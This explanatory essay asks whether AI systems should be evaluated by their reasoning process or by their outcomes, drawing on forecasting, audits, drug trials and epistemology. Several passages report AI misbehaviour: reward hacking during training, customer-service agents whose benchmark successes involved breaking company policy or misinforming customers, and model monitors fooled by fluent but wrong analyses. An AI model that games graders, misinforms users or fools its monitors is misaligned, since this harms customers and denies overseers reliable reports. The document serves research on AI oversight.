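# Should AI evaluation demand a transparent process or only reliable outcomes?

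## What does it mean to judge an AI system by its process or by its outcomes?

Outcome evaluation judges an AI system by whether its outputs, or their results in the world, are correct or good. Process evaluation judges the system by how it reached those outputs. Teachers face the same choice when they mark mathematics, and can give credit for the final answer, the working, or a mixture of the two. The choice matters more with AI because people now use these systems to audit patient records, write software and handle payments, often where nobody will check the answer again. It also matters more because the working that a system displays may not be the working that produced its answer.

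### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), it calculates a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections in a large network of simple computing units. An algorithm rather than a person sets the weights. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and the algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

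Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model produces an output, a person or an automatic checker scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Scores can reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, whether the answer is correct. Outcome supervision rewards only the final result, while process supervision rewards the quality of the individual steps. Which method trains better models is an empirical question.

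A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers. It generates this working the same way it generates any other text. Reasoning traces "really are just text", as the programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in August 2026. The model generates a special marker, then the working, then another marker and the answer, and the surrounding software sends the working to a separate channel. Writing out the working helps because each new token depends on the text before it, so the model can use the result of one step in the next. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

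The Safety Report gives an example, with responses adapted from real ones, in which models are asked what is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it neatly, line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean. At one point, though, its chain of thought treats the pencil and the candle as good fits *because* being up high or being drowned is not key to them, which is if anything a reason against them. A grader judging only the outcome would give the reasoning model full marks, while one judging the process would have to decide how much that faulty step matters.

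### Three things called "process"

An AI system's "process" can mean three things. The first is how its developers made it, including the data they gathered, the training methods they chose, and the checks they ran. The second is the reasoning the system writes. The third is the internal computation that turns the input into each output token.

These differ in practice. In April 2024, Amsterdam's public register of algorithms had an entry for a system that estimates the risk of illegal holiday rental. Its "Performance" section described the merits of the chosen type of model and the danger of fitting it too closely to past data. Readers could not tell from this information about development how often the system was right. Developers can follow every recommended step and still be surprised by their model's faults. Written reasoning does concern the particular answer, but the sugar-cube justification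 shows how easily a model can produce a fluent account of a wrong one. The internal computation certainly produced the answer, but it consists of an enormous quantity of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

Here, a reasoning record means any written account of how a system reached an output, whether the system wrote it while working or afterwards. Agents, which are models with tools that let them search, run code or change a database, also leave a log of their actions. Ordinary software keeps this log, so it is good evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show why the agent did it.

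### Training, testing and use

The timing of the judging also matters. During training, a grade changes the model. Whatever the grader rewards becomes more common, including faults the grader fails to notice, and a model can learn to score highly in a way the designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Testing before release leaves the model unchanged, and people use the grades to decide whether to release it, restrict it or train it further. Testers usually have a list of correct answers.

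When an AI system is in use, nobody has a list of correct answers, since a user who already knew the answer would have little reason to ask. The result may show up within seconds, as when a program crashes, or after decades, as with a forecast of a policy's long-term effects. A monitor (a person or another model that inspects outputs as they come) therefore often has to act before any outcome exists, and the reasoning record and the action log may be the only evidence available beyond the output itself.

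### Four levels of access to the reasoning

How much an evaluator can learn from an AI system's reasoning depends on which version of it they see. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels, ordered by their distance from the computation.

The most direct evidence of a model's process is its internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. A researcher with access to them can test which ones influence the answer by altering them and running the model again. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that outside researchers cannot do any internal evaluation of many leading systems, because the developers do not share weights or activations.

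The next kind of record is the raw trace, the full chain of thought as the model wrote it. The trace is easier to read than activations, but it may omit factors that drove the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which a reasoning record reflects the computation that produced the output, and researchers have devised several tests of it. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral gave users and developers the raw trace as of March 2026.

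Other companies release a summary instead of the raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens but offers an optional summary. Anthropic's documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought, that a different model writes the summary, and that newer models provide no summary unless the developer asks for it. A summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-corrections that a monitor might have used to judge how reliable the answer was. It can also make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, or introduce claims that the original reasoning does not support.

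The explanation that the user reads in the final answer or report is furthest from the computation. Li and colleagues warn that it may serve clarity, company policy or persuasion more than fidelity to the reasoning. Their experiments covered only activations and raw traces, so they did not measure these last two losses. Some evidence suggests, though, that readers put more trust in accounts that are further from the computation. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowest for comprehensibility and apparent faithfulness, below summaries and after-the-fact explanations of the same traces.

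Seeing more of a system's process does not guarantee that a monitor will judge it better. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can detect a stated property of a system's behaviour from the material it is shown, and it depends on the monitor as much as on the material. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models a set of programs, another model's security analysis of each, and the reference answers. According to one analysis, null characters inside a piece of text would make the program underestimate the text's length and so overflow the memory set aside for a copy. That is wrong, because the copying functions stop at the same null character as the function that measures the length. All three jurors accepted the analysis, but a human expert rejected it. Of 34 incorrect analyses written by three models, the jury marked only 4 as incorrect and gave most of the rest partial or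 full credit. Stronger monitors now exist and would probably do better.

The same researchers report a case where the trace added nothing. They told a model that an expert endorsed a wrong option and asked a monitor to detect when the model had been swayed. The monitor was right on all 22 test cases, but so was a simple rule that used only the final answer.

### One hundred answers, three scores

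Suppose a hospital asks an AI system 100 questions about whether staff followed a treatment protocol, and an expert later checks both its answers and its reasoning.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Wrong answer | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

In the ten right answers with unsound reasoning, the system might have copied a conclusion from the discharge letter without checking when the patient received each drug. In the four wrong answers with sound reasoning, a misdated test in the record might have caused the error. A grader who judges only outcomes gives the system 90, one who judges only the process gives it 84, and one who demands both gives it 80.

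The score of 90% is a good forecast of accuracy on new cases of the same kind. With a sample of 100, the true rate probably lies between about 83% and 94%. This holds however the system reasoned, because copying discharge letters will keep working as long as the letters stay as reliable as they were. The forecast may fail if the cases change. Sound reasoning led to a right answer 80 times in 84, or 95% of the time, and unsound reasoning 10 times in 16, or about 63%. If sound reasoning stays as accurate and the system uses it as often as before, accuracy on the new cases will be 80 + 16*q* per hundred, where *q* is the share of unsound attempts that give the right answer. Accuracy falls to 88% if the hospital changes its letters so that copying works only half the time, and to 80% if copying always misleads.

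The strictest score therefore also predicts how the system would do if every shortcut failed. The system could still do worse, since a method that was sound on the old cases can break on new ones. The score of 84 predicts how often the system will approach the question properly. It also separates the four errors that call for fixing the records from those that call for fixing the system. The outcome score cannot distinguish this system from another that also got 90 right, all by sound reasoning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) lists what may lie behind a correct solution: a method that transfers to new problems, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb, extensive search, or a large number of attempts.

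The hospital example has a real counterpart in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which had 16 AI systems audit 750 cases built from real patient records. Their accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. When the researchers credited only correct verdicts reached without a prohibited shortcut, scores dropped by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and the ranking of the systems changed. For the worst affected system, about one in five correct verdicts involved such a shortcut. The test uses the logged searches and calculations and the evidence cited for each verdict, not the systems' private reasoning.

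The gap can be much wider. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models acting as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, and found that 27% to 78% of the successes counted by the benchmark involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. GPT-5, one of the three models, judged what counted as a violation, including in its own conduct, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. These violations also differ from the copied discharge letter because a misinformed customer is already worse off, whatever happens on the next case.

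Mathematics is at the other extreme. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on a standard set of mathematics problems, because so many wrong answers are available that bad reasoning seldom lands on the right one. When models had to pick the better of two responses, they often picked correctly and gave a flawed critique. With two options a guess is right half the time. (The researchers scored critiques by their similarity to human ones, so a good but unusual reason may have counted as a flaw.)

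All this assumes that a process grader can tell sound reasoning from unsound. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested that with mathematics solutions that kept the right answer but had a flawed argument: steps were shuffled or missing, a premise had been removed from the question, or the reasoning was circular. Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, passed about 17% of these solutions as flawless, and GPT-5 passed 48%. A grader with those error rates would accept two to five of the ten lucky answers in the hospital example, raising the score from 84 to between 86 and 89. On an easier set of problems, human graders caught about 75% of the flaws, compared with 81% accuracy when solving such problems themselves. They did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step, though a skipped step may not always make an argument unsound. Even so, the models'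 errors were not random. The right answer made them more likely to approve a solution, so a process grader of that kind is partly grading the outcome.

### The two positions, and the one between

*The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, makes the strongest case for process. Ought set out to build "process-based systems", which it defined as systems with human-understandable steps and direct supervision of each step. It argues first that, for many of the most important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and AI safety research, outcomes arrive too late or never, so evaluators can only judge the process. Second, where outcomes can be measured, a capable enough system will find ways to improve the measurement without improving the result. On this view, engineers already rely on process. They expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they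 understood its parts and its plan, even though they had no record of earlier telescopes like it.

Defenders of outcome evaluation reply that results are what people want from a system, that anything else is a proxy, and that a correct answer is correct however the system found it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises scoring answers but grants that it is simple, objective and comparable across models. Scoring reasoning requires trusting a record that may not reflect the computation, and a grader who may be fooled by that record. Ought also concedes that training a whole system directly on results can almost always win on any one metric, and that structured systems lost badly in vision and language processing.

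A third view, between these two, is that the answer depends on the task. Ought itself expected most systems to fall in between, and gave WebGPT as an example. This question-answering system searches, extracts and summarises in steps that people can read, but it learns which searches to make from people's ratings of its final answers. On this view, an evaluator should ask whether outcomes arrive in time, how easily a shortcut can produce a right answer, and whether new cases will resemble the old ones. Answering these questions takes some knowledge of the process. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, could measure how much shortcuts contributed to their systems' results only because they had logged every search.

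## Why do some fields demand a repeatable method while others grade results and judgment?

Long before AI, different fields made different choices about whether to judge a method or its results. An experimenter must publish a procedure that a stranger could follow, and an auditor must keep a file that another auditor could check. A forecaster may use any method, as long as the forecasts come true about as often as the stated probabilities imply. Each of these rules guards against a particular failure.

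### Experiments and audits

The methods section of a scientific paper describes who or what the researchers studied, what they measured and how they analysed it. Reviewers read it, and another laboratory can use it to repeat the experiment. Requiring this description guards against results that came from chance, error or some peculiarity of one laboratory.

A published method may not show that a researcher tried several analyses and reported only the one that worked. Many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs ten independent analyses on pure noise therefore has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding at least one "significant" result. Preregistration prevents this. Researchers deposit their hypotheses and analysis plan in a public archive before they collect data, so that readers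 can tell the planned tests from later ideas. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) went further in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of a 1988 psychology experiment. Two members of the team wrote separate plans, and the team registered both and followed the strictest combination. They also fixed in advance the grounds for excluding participants, and labelled as exploratory an analysis that neither plan had mentioned.

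The best test of a published method is to use it again. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, for which teams of researchers repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They used the original materials where they could get them, and designs with a high chance of detecting the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, and the replications' effects were about half as large. Peer reviewers had approved the original papers, including their methods sections, so reading the method was not enough to tell whether the results would replicate.

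A larger project, the SCORE programme, published its results in April 2026. It involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 articles from 62 journals, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes its work on reproducibility (whether the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer), robustness (whether other reasonable analyses of those data agree) and replicability (whether new data do). In the replicability work, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Reviewers checked each plan beforehand, and the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The replications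 found the original pattern, with statistical significance, for 151 claims (55%). The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, so the typical effect explained about 1% of the variation in the data, down from about 6%.

Neither project shows that every failed claim was false. Almost all the original results were positive, and a study that reached significance partly by luck will probably give a weaker result when repeated, even if its claim is true. The definition of success is also open to dispute. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* also reports that thirteen ways of scoring replication gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%.

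Experimental science demands an account of the method largely so that other people can replicate the experiment. Replication is itself a test of outcomes. The second laboratory follows the same method and checks the result, without judging how well the first one reasoned.

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair. Later events seldom settle whether that opinion was right, because a company can go bankrupt with honest accounts or prosper for years with false ones. Supervisors therefore inspect the work. International standards require a file clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it found and how it reached its main conclusions. This requirement guards against auditors signing without looking, which is tempting because the company under audit pays the fee. But auditors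 may come to care more about completing the file than about finding fraud.

### Forecasts, drugs and essays

Forecasters are graded almost entirely on results. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it didn't). It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). If a forecaster gives one of two election candidates a 75% chance and the other 25%, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125 if the favorite wins and (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125 if the favorite loses. A forecaster who gives each candidate 50% scores 0.5 whoever wins.

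The rule discourages vague or boastful prediction, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the true chance is 75%, a forecaster who says so averages 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375, where lower is better. A forecaster who claims certainty scores 0 three times out of four and 2 the fourth time, an average of 0.5.

On any single question, though, the boaster has a 75% chance of beating the honest forecaster. If both keep answering independent questions, the boaster stays ahead only while fewer than one answer in eight is wrong. The chance of that is about 9% after 20 questions and 0.1% after 100. A grader who looks only at results therefore needs many of them. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) had more than 150,000 forecasts to score, made by 743 people about 199 world events over two years.

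Medicine grades drugs by results too. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment, often a placebo, and compare what happens to the two groups. Because assignment is by chance, the groups differ only in their treatment and in random ways that shrink as the trial grows. Nobody has to know how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

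Trials guard against trusting a treatment just because the explanation of how it works is convincing. In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, and they had drugs to suppress them. Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, to 755 patients and a placebo to 743. Sixty-three patients died on the drugs and 26 on the placebo. The treatment killed people even though the reasoning behind it was sensible and each step had some evidence to support it.

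Although regulators judge a drug by its outcomes, they are strict about the process of the trial. They want to see the protocol, the method of assigning patients and the analysis plan, because a researcher who could choose which patients got the drug, or which results to count, could make an ineffective drug look effective.

No later event will show whether an essay or a piano recital was good, so examiners inspect the work itself and apply trained judgment. Any mechanical rule, such as counting spelling mistakes or wrong notes, would reward dull competence. Examiners do not normally ask how many drafts the student wrote. The main danger is a biased or erratic grader, and the usual remedies are anonymity, second markers and panels. Examiners may also have to explain their grades. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* notes that university teachers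 have to provide arguments for theirs on request.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, used these remedies to grade short written justifications for political forecasts. An average of about 11 trained raters scored each justification from one to five, without seeing the writer's name or probability estimate. The researchers then calculated how much higher or lower each rater tended to score than others who had read the same texts, and subtracted the difference. This corrects for a harsh rater, but not for preferences that all the raters share.

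### Ouchi's scheme

Management theory offers a general explanation for these differences. Ouchi (1979) argued in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* that the right form of control depends on whether an organisation can measure its outputs and whether it understands how work produces them.

| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
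| Outputs easy to measure | Control behaviour or outputs (Apollo Moon programme) | Control outputs (fashion boutique) |
| Outputs hard to measure | Control behaviour (tin-can factory) | Control membership (research laboratory) |

In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees everyone follow the right steps knows the cans are good without looking at them. Nobody can write down the steps that make a good fashion buyer, but a shop can judge the buyer's results by measuring sales, profit margins and the discounts needed to clear leftover dresses. Apollo's managers could have used either kind of control, since engineers could specify every step and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. They had hundreds of controllers watch the steps because a single failure would have been unacceptable.

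Managers of a research laboratory can't specify the steps that lead to a discovery, and the value of a discovery may take as long as fifty years to become clear. They can, however, control membership. They hire people whose long training has taught them to care about the right things, and use seminars, conferences and publication to maintain those values. Ouchi called this "clan" control, and saw similar rituals in hospitals, schools and investment banks.

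Controlling outputs can also be cheaper than supervising the work. Ouchi worked with a company whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with only 22 employees, because they could compare competing bids without studying how each supplier made its parts. The company's warehousing operation had about 1,400 employees, including about 150 managers, and its foremen spent much of their time watching people work. Part of the gap exists because warehouse staff also have to move the boxes.

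Forecasting and drug trials match the boutique in the table, auditing roughly matches the factory, and essay marking relies on membership, in that examiners need qualifications. Experimental science fits less well, because preregistration lets others inspect some of what scientists do and replication helps measure their output, whereas Ouchi saw a field that had to trust its members. The Open Science Collaboration's results give some support to this move away from trust, since the strength of the original evidence predicted successful replication better than the characteristics of the teams did.

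The scheme describes what an organisation can sensibly do, but managers may have other motives. In an earlier study of employees at five levels of the hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that managers supervised behaviour when they understood how the work produced results, but measured outputs when they needed to give legitimate evidence of performance. Managers may therefore favour a number because it is easy to defend, whether or not it measures the right thing.

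### How a result colours the judgment of a decision

People who know the result of a decision have trouble judging the decision separately. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

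Perhaps the students suspected that the physician knew something more. A later experiment used gambles to rule this out. In one, a man could take either $200 or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. The researchers told participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble and that the man knew nothing relevant that they didn't. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome also affected ratings when he took the safe $200, which got 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

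The replication by Aiyer and colleagues used the heart operation, with 692 participants who each read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not count, so their ratings seemed to violate their own standards. But most participants in the replication thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 leaned the other way, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96), though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few people. For the majority, calling this a bias depends on an argument about what makes a decision good, which is that nobody can base a choice on information that does not exist yet.

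Even on that argument, results can be evidence about a decision. A judge who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably suspect that a disaster had warning signs, which is why governments hold inquiries into space-shuttle accidents and not into successful launches. Someone who faces similar decisions repeatedly can also use the results to correct their probability estimates. Both reasons for looking at results apply to an AI system that handles many similar cases through a computation nobody can read.

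### Experiments on accountability

The choice of standard also changes how people work. People under process accountability expect to justify how they reached a decision, while those under outcome accountability answer only for the result.

Early experiments favoured process. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes one by Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in which people judged the attitudes of others. Those who had to account for their process gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that the things they called 70% likely turned out true closer to 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates explained that outcome accountability adds pressure without guidance. Other researchers found that outcome accountability made people less attentive and more inclined to keep putting money into failing ventures.

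Later results were less uniform. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability helped with simple tasks, in which each piece of information counts separately, but not with complex ones, in which the meaning of one piece depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports no benefit.

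Patil and colleagues also doubted that the early findings would carry over to real organisations. Participants under process accountability usually did not know what their evaluators considered a good process, so they had to think broadly enough to satisfy anyone. Employees usually know the approved procedure and can simply follow it. In many of the experiments, an interviewer also asked participants under process accountability about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while participants under outcome accountability sometimes got only a cash bonus for a good result.

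Almost all of these experiments lasted a single session and used stable tasks with known answers. Chang and colleagues ran theirs for ten months, from August 2014 to June 2015, on questions that nobody knew how best to answer. The 1,850 volunteers forecast, for example, whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. They could answer up to 137 questions and revise each forecast until the question closed. All had 90 minutes of training in good forecasting practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

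The researchers randomly assigned these volunteers to one of three standards. Outcome forecasters got Brier scores and a ranking. Process forecasters got a score out of 100, half from ratings of their written justifications and half from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and citing sources. Hybrid forecasters got both, with equal weight. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.277, the hybrid group 0.297 and the process group 0.330 (lower is better). On two-option questions, a forecaster would score about 0.277 by giving the right answer a 63% chance every time, and about 0.330 by giving it a 59% chance.

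The differences were smaller for individual forecasters. Process and outcome forecasters did about equally well on early questions, but outcome forecasters did better on later ones. Hybrid forecasters did about as well as outcome forecasters throughout. The experiment therefore qualifies the earlier warning against outcome accountability. In a single session, people feel the pressure of being judged on results but have no time to learn from them. Outcome forecasters in this experiment received new accuracy scores about three times a month on average, and each result could teach them something the guidelines had left out.

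The process group did better at sharing knowledge. Independent forecasters who read the justifications changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of readings for the process group, 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was similar for all three groups. Having to explain themselves made people more persuasive, so more readers benefited, but it did not make the advice more useful to the readers who took it.

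In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the guidelines more were more accurate, yet the group with the most reason to use them was the least accurate. A likely explanation is that keen forecasters both follow good practice and forecast well, so rewarding good practice makes forecasters follow it more without making them keener. Chang and colleagues suggest instead that attention to approved practice discourages people from experimenting.

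The experiment tested only one version of each standard, and a better process score might have closed the gap. Process forecasters learned how each question turned out but did not see their detailed accuracy scores until the end, so they had poorer feedback as well as a different incentive. More of them also dropped out. Among people working alone, 78% of the process group stayed to the end, compared with 86% of the outcome group. A group with no accountability did much worse than the outcome group it was compared with (0.411 against 0.282), but it had no training or feedback, and the researchers concede that the two groups were not well matched.

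### Conditions that favour each standard

The most important factor is how soon and how often outcomes appear, because a field cannot grade results it does not have. Political forecasters see dozens of results a year, but auditors seldom learn for certain that an opinion was right, and a research laboratory may wait decades for an outcome. Even when results are frequent, grading them is not enough if a single bad one is intolerable, as the Apollo programme shows.

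When there are only a few outcomes, they may reflect luck, which is a reason to inspect the process. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe agencies that must predict what may be unpredictable and are blamed for both false alarms and missed threats. An agency blamed for each miss separately will learn mainly to avoid repeating its last mistake. With many comparable outcomes, however, luck averages out. Any one patient in a drug trial may recover or die for reasons unrelated to the drug, but the difference between two large groups is informative. The more luck affects outcomes, the more of them evaluators need, and they would do well to set the number in advance because a single vivid result can sway even people who think it shouldn't.

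Either standard can fail if the people being judged can game the measure. The Brier score rewards honesty on each question, but a forecaster could still look good by answering only easy ones, so Chang and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Process measures are often easier to game. Anyone can add links to a justification, and the same researchers did not tell forecasters exactly which behaviours counted. The risk of gaming applies to AI more directly than some of the psychology does. There is little reason to expect a language model to get nervous as a batter does, but training pushes it towards whatever the grader rewards, whether that is a correct answer or a persuasive justification.

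Finally, a process standard is more useful when others must build on the work. People can act on a good forecast without knowing how it was made, and they have little use for it after the event. But other experiments build on an experimental result, and the next laboratory needs the method to extend the result or find out why it fails. Mathematicians ask for proofs, and courts usually state their reasons, partly because others will rely on them later. Where both accuracy and reuse matter, combining process and outcome standards may be worth the added complexity. In the forecasting tournament, the hybrid group kept about 70% of the process group's advantage in persuading readers and lost about 40% of the outcome group's advantage in accuracy over the process group.

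## Can a good track record justify trusting a system that nobody understands?

A doctor who accepts an AI system's diagnosis may have no reason to believe it except that the system has usually been right. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked whether that kind of reason is enough to make a belief justified, meaning properly held rather than a lucky guess. Some look at how often the method behind the belief leads to the truth, and others look at the believer's grounds for it.

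### Reliabilism and internalism

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave the first approach its standard form. He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. This view, called process reliabilism, explains why someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far off, since distant glimpses mislead people more often.

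The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. A true belief can also be unjustified, as when one of Goldman's characters believes a complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Reliabilism judges a belief by the process behind it and the process by its outcomes, which differs from marking each answer right or wrong. In the earlier hospital audit example, a reliabilist would want to know how often copying from a discharge letter gives the right answer, and would not object to copying in itself.

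Goldman did not require believers to know that the process behind their belief is reliable, or to be able to defend the belief. People often forget where they learned a fact, and he thought their belief could still be justified if the original evidence was good and their memory was sound. He also wanted to allow that animals and young children have justified beliefs.

This broke with internalism, which Beddor (2026) describes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* as the attempt to explain justification through factors accessible to the believer's own mind. Most modern internalists hold that a belief is justified when the believer's evidence supports it. They can cite the case of a woman deceived by a demon that feeds her a perfect illusion of ordinary life. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false, so her perception is unreliable, yet many people judge her as justified as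 anyone else with the same experiences.

### BonJour's clairvoyant

The case of the demon's victim suggests that a belief can be justified without a reliable process. For AI, it is more pressing to ask whether a reliable process is enough. In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour argued that it isn't, using an example that Beddor retells. Norman is a clairvoyant whose hunches are always correct. He has never checked them and has no evidence for or against his having this power. One morning he has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and he believes it. Because the process is reliable, the belief is justified according to simple reliabilism.

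BonJour considered two versions of the story. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he believes it for no reason, and any belief based on it is just as unfounded. If he doesn't believe he is clairvoyant, as far as he can tell he has no way of knowing where the president is, and he ought to give up his belief about it. BonJour called Norman's belief about the president "epistemically irrational and irresponsible" in both cases.

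Reliabilists have several replies. Goldman had already discussed a man whose accurate childhood memories are falsely called delusions by his parents. The man has every reason to believe his parents, but he keeps trusting the memories. To handle this case, Goldman added the condition that a belief is justified only if the person had no other reliable process available, such as weighing evidence already in mind, that would have led them to give it up. This condition makes Norman's belief unjustified only if he already knows something that should make him doubt his hunches. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments depend on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. One could hold, for example, that Norman is careless but his belief is still justified.

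Norman's hunches are reliable, though, but nobody has checked how often they are right, and that missing track record is what matters to people deciding whether to trust a machine. If he had written down 200 hunches and checked them against the newspapers, he would have good evidence for the next one, even without knowing how clairvoyance works, and an internalist could accept his belief. Goldman similarly argues in a note that if people learned from experience that wishful thinking was reliable and relied on that lesson, their beliefs would be justified in an unproblematic way.

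BonJour's example therefore counts against trusting a system that merely happens to be reliable, but not against trusting one that people have tested, even if they don't understand it. A doctor who believes a diagnosis only because it appeared on the screen is in Norman's position, even if the hospital has extensive evidence that the system works, but a colleague who has read that evidence is not.

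### What it means not to understand a system

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in work on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether the result is right. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Since opacity depends on what a person knows, a simple program that prints a greeting is not opaque to someone who already knows how the processor and its circuits work, as Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for Trust*.

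They compare a computation to a mathematical proof. To verify a proof, a reader must have access to every step and be able to check them all in a finite time. A large simulation meets neither condition, because the machine produces and discards steps far faster than anyone can follow.

Neural networks are hard to understand partly because their computations are so long. In *Transparent AI*, Mishra (2021) describes another kind of opacity, caused by a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of variables and the way humans reason and interpret. Someone with unlimited patience could check every multiplication in a network that detects tumours and still not know why those particular weights detect them.

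### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, holds that researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results without surveying every step. Otherwise, nobody would be justified in believing a large climate simulation. The theory starts by applying to computers Goldman's principle that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so a researcher's belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They borrow Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine, where one good cup makes the next likely to be good only if the machine is reliable and the first cup wasn't just luck.

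Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman by requiring that researchers be able to give reasons for thinking that the simulation is reliable, and for trusting the methods they used to establish this. Researchers don't have to justify each step of the calculation, but they still face the internalist demand for reasons to trust the system that performs it. A researcher who, like Norman, had no such reasons would fail the test even if the system were reliable. The requirement also invites a regress, since each method needs another to support it, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the regress ends.

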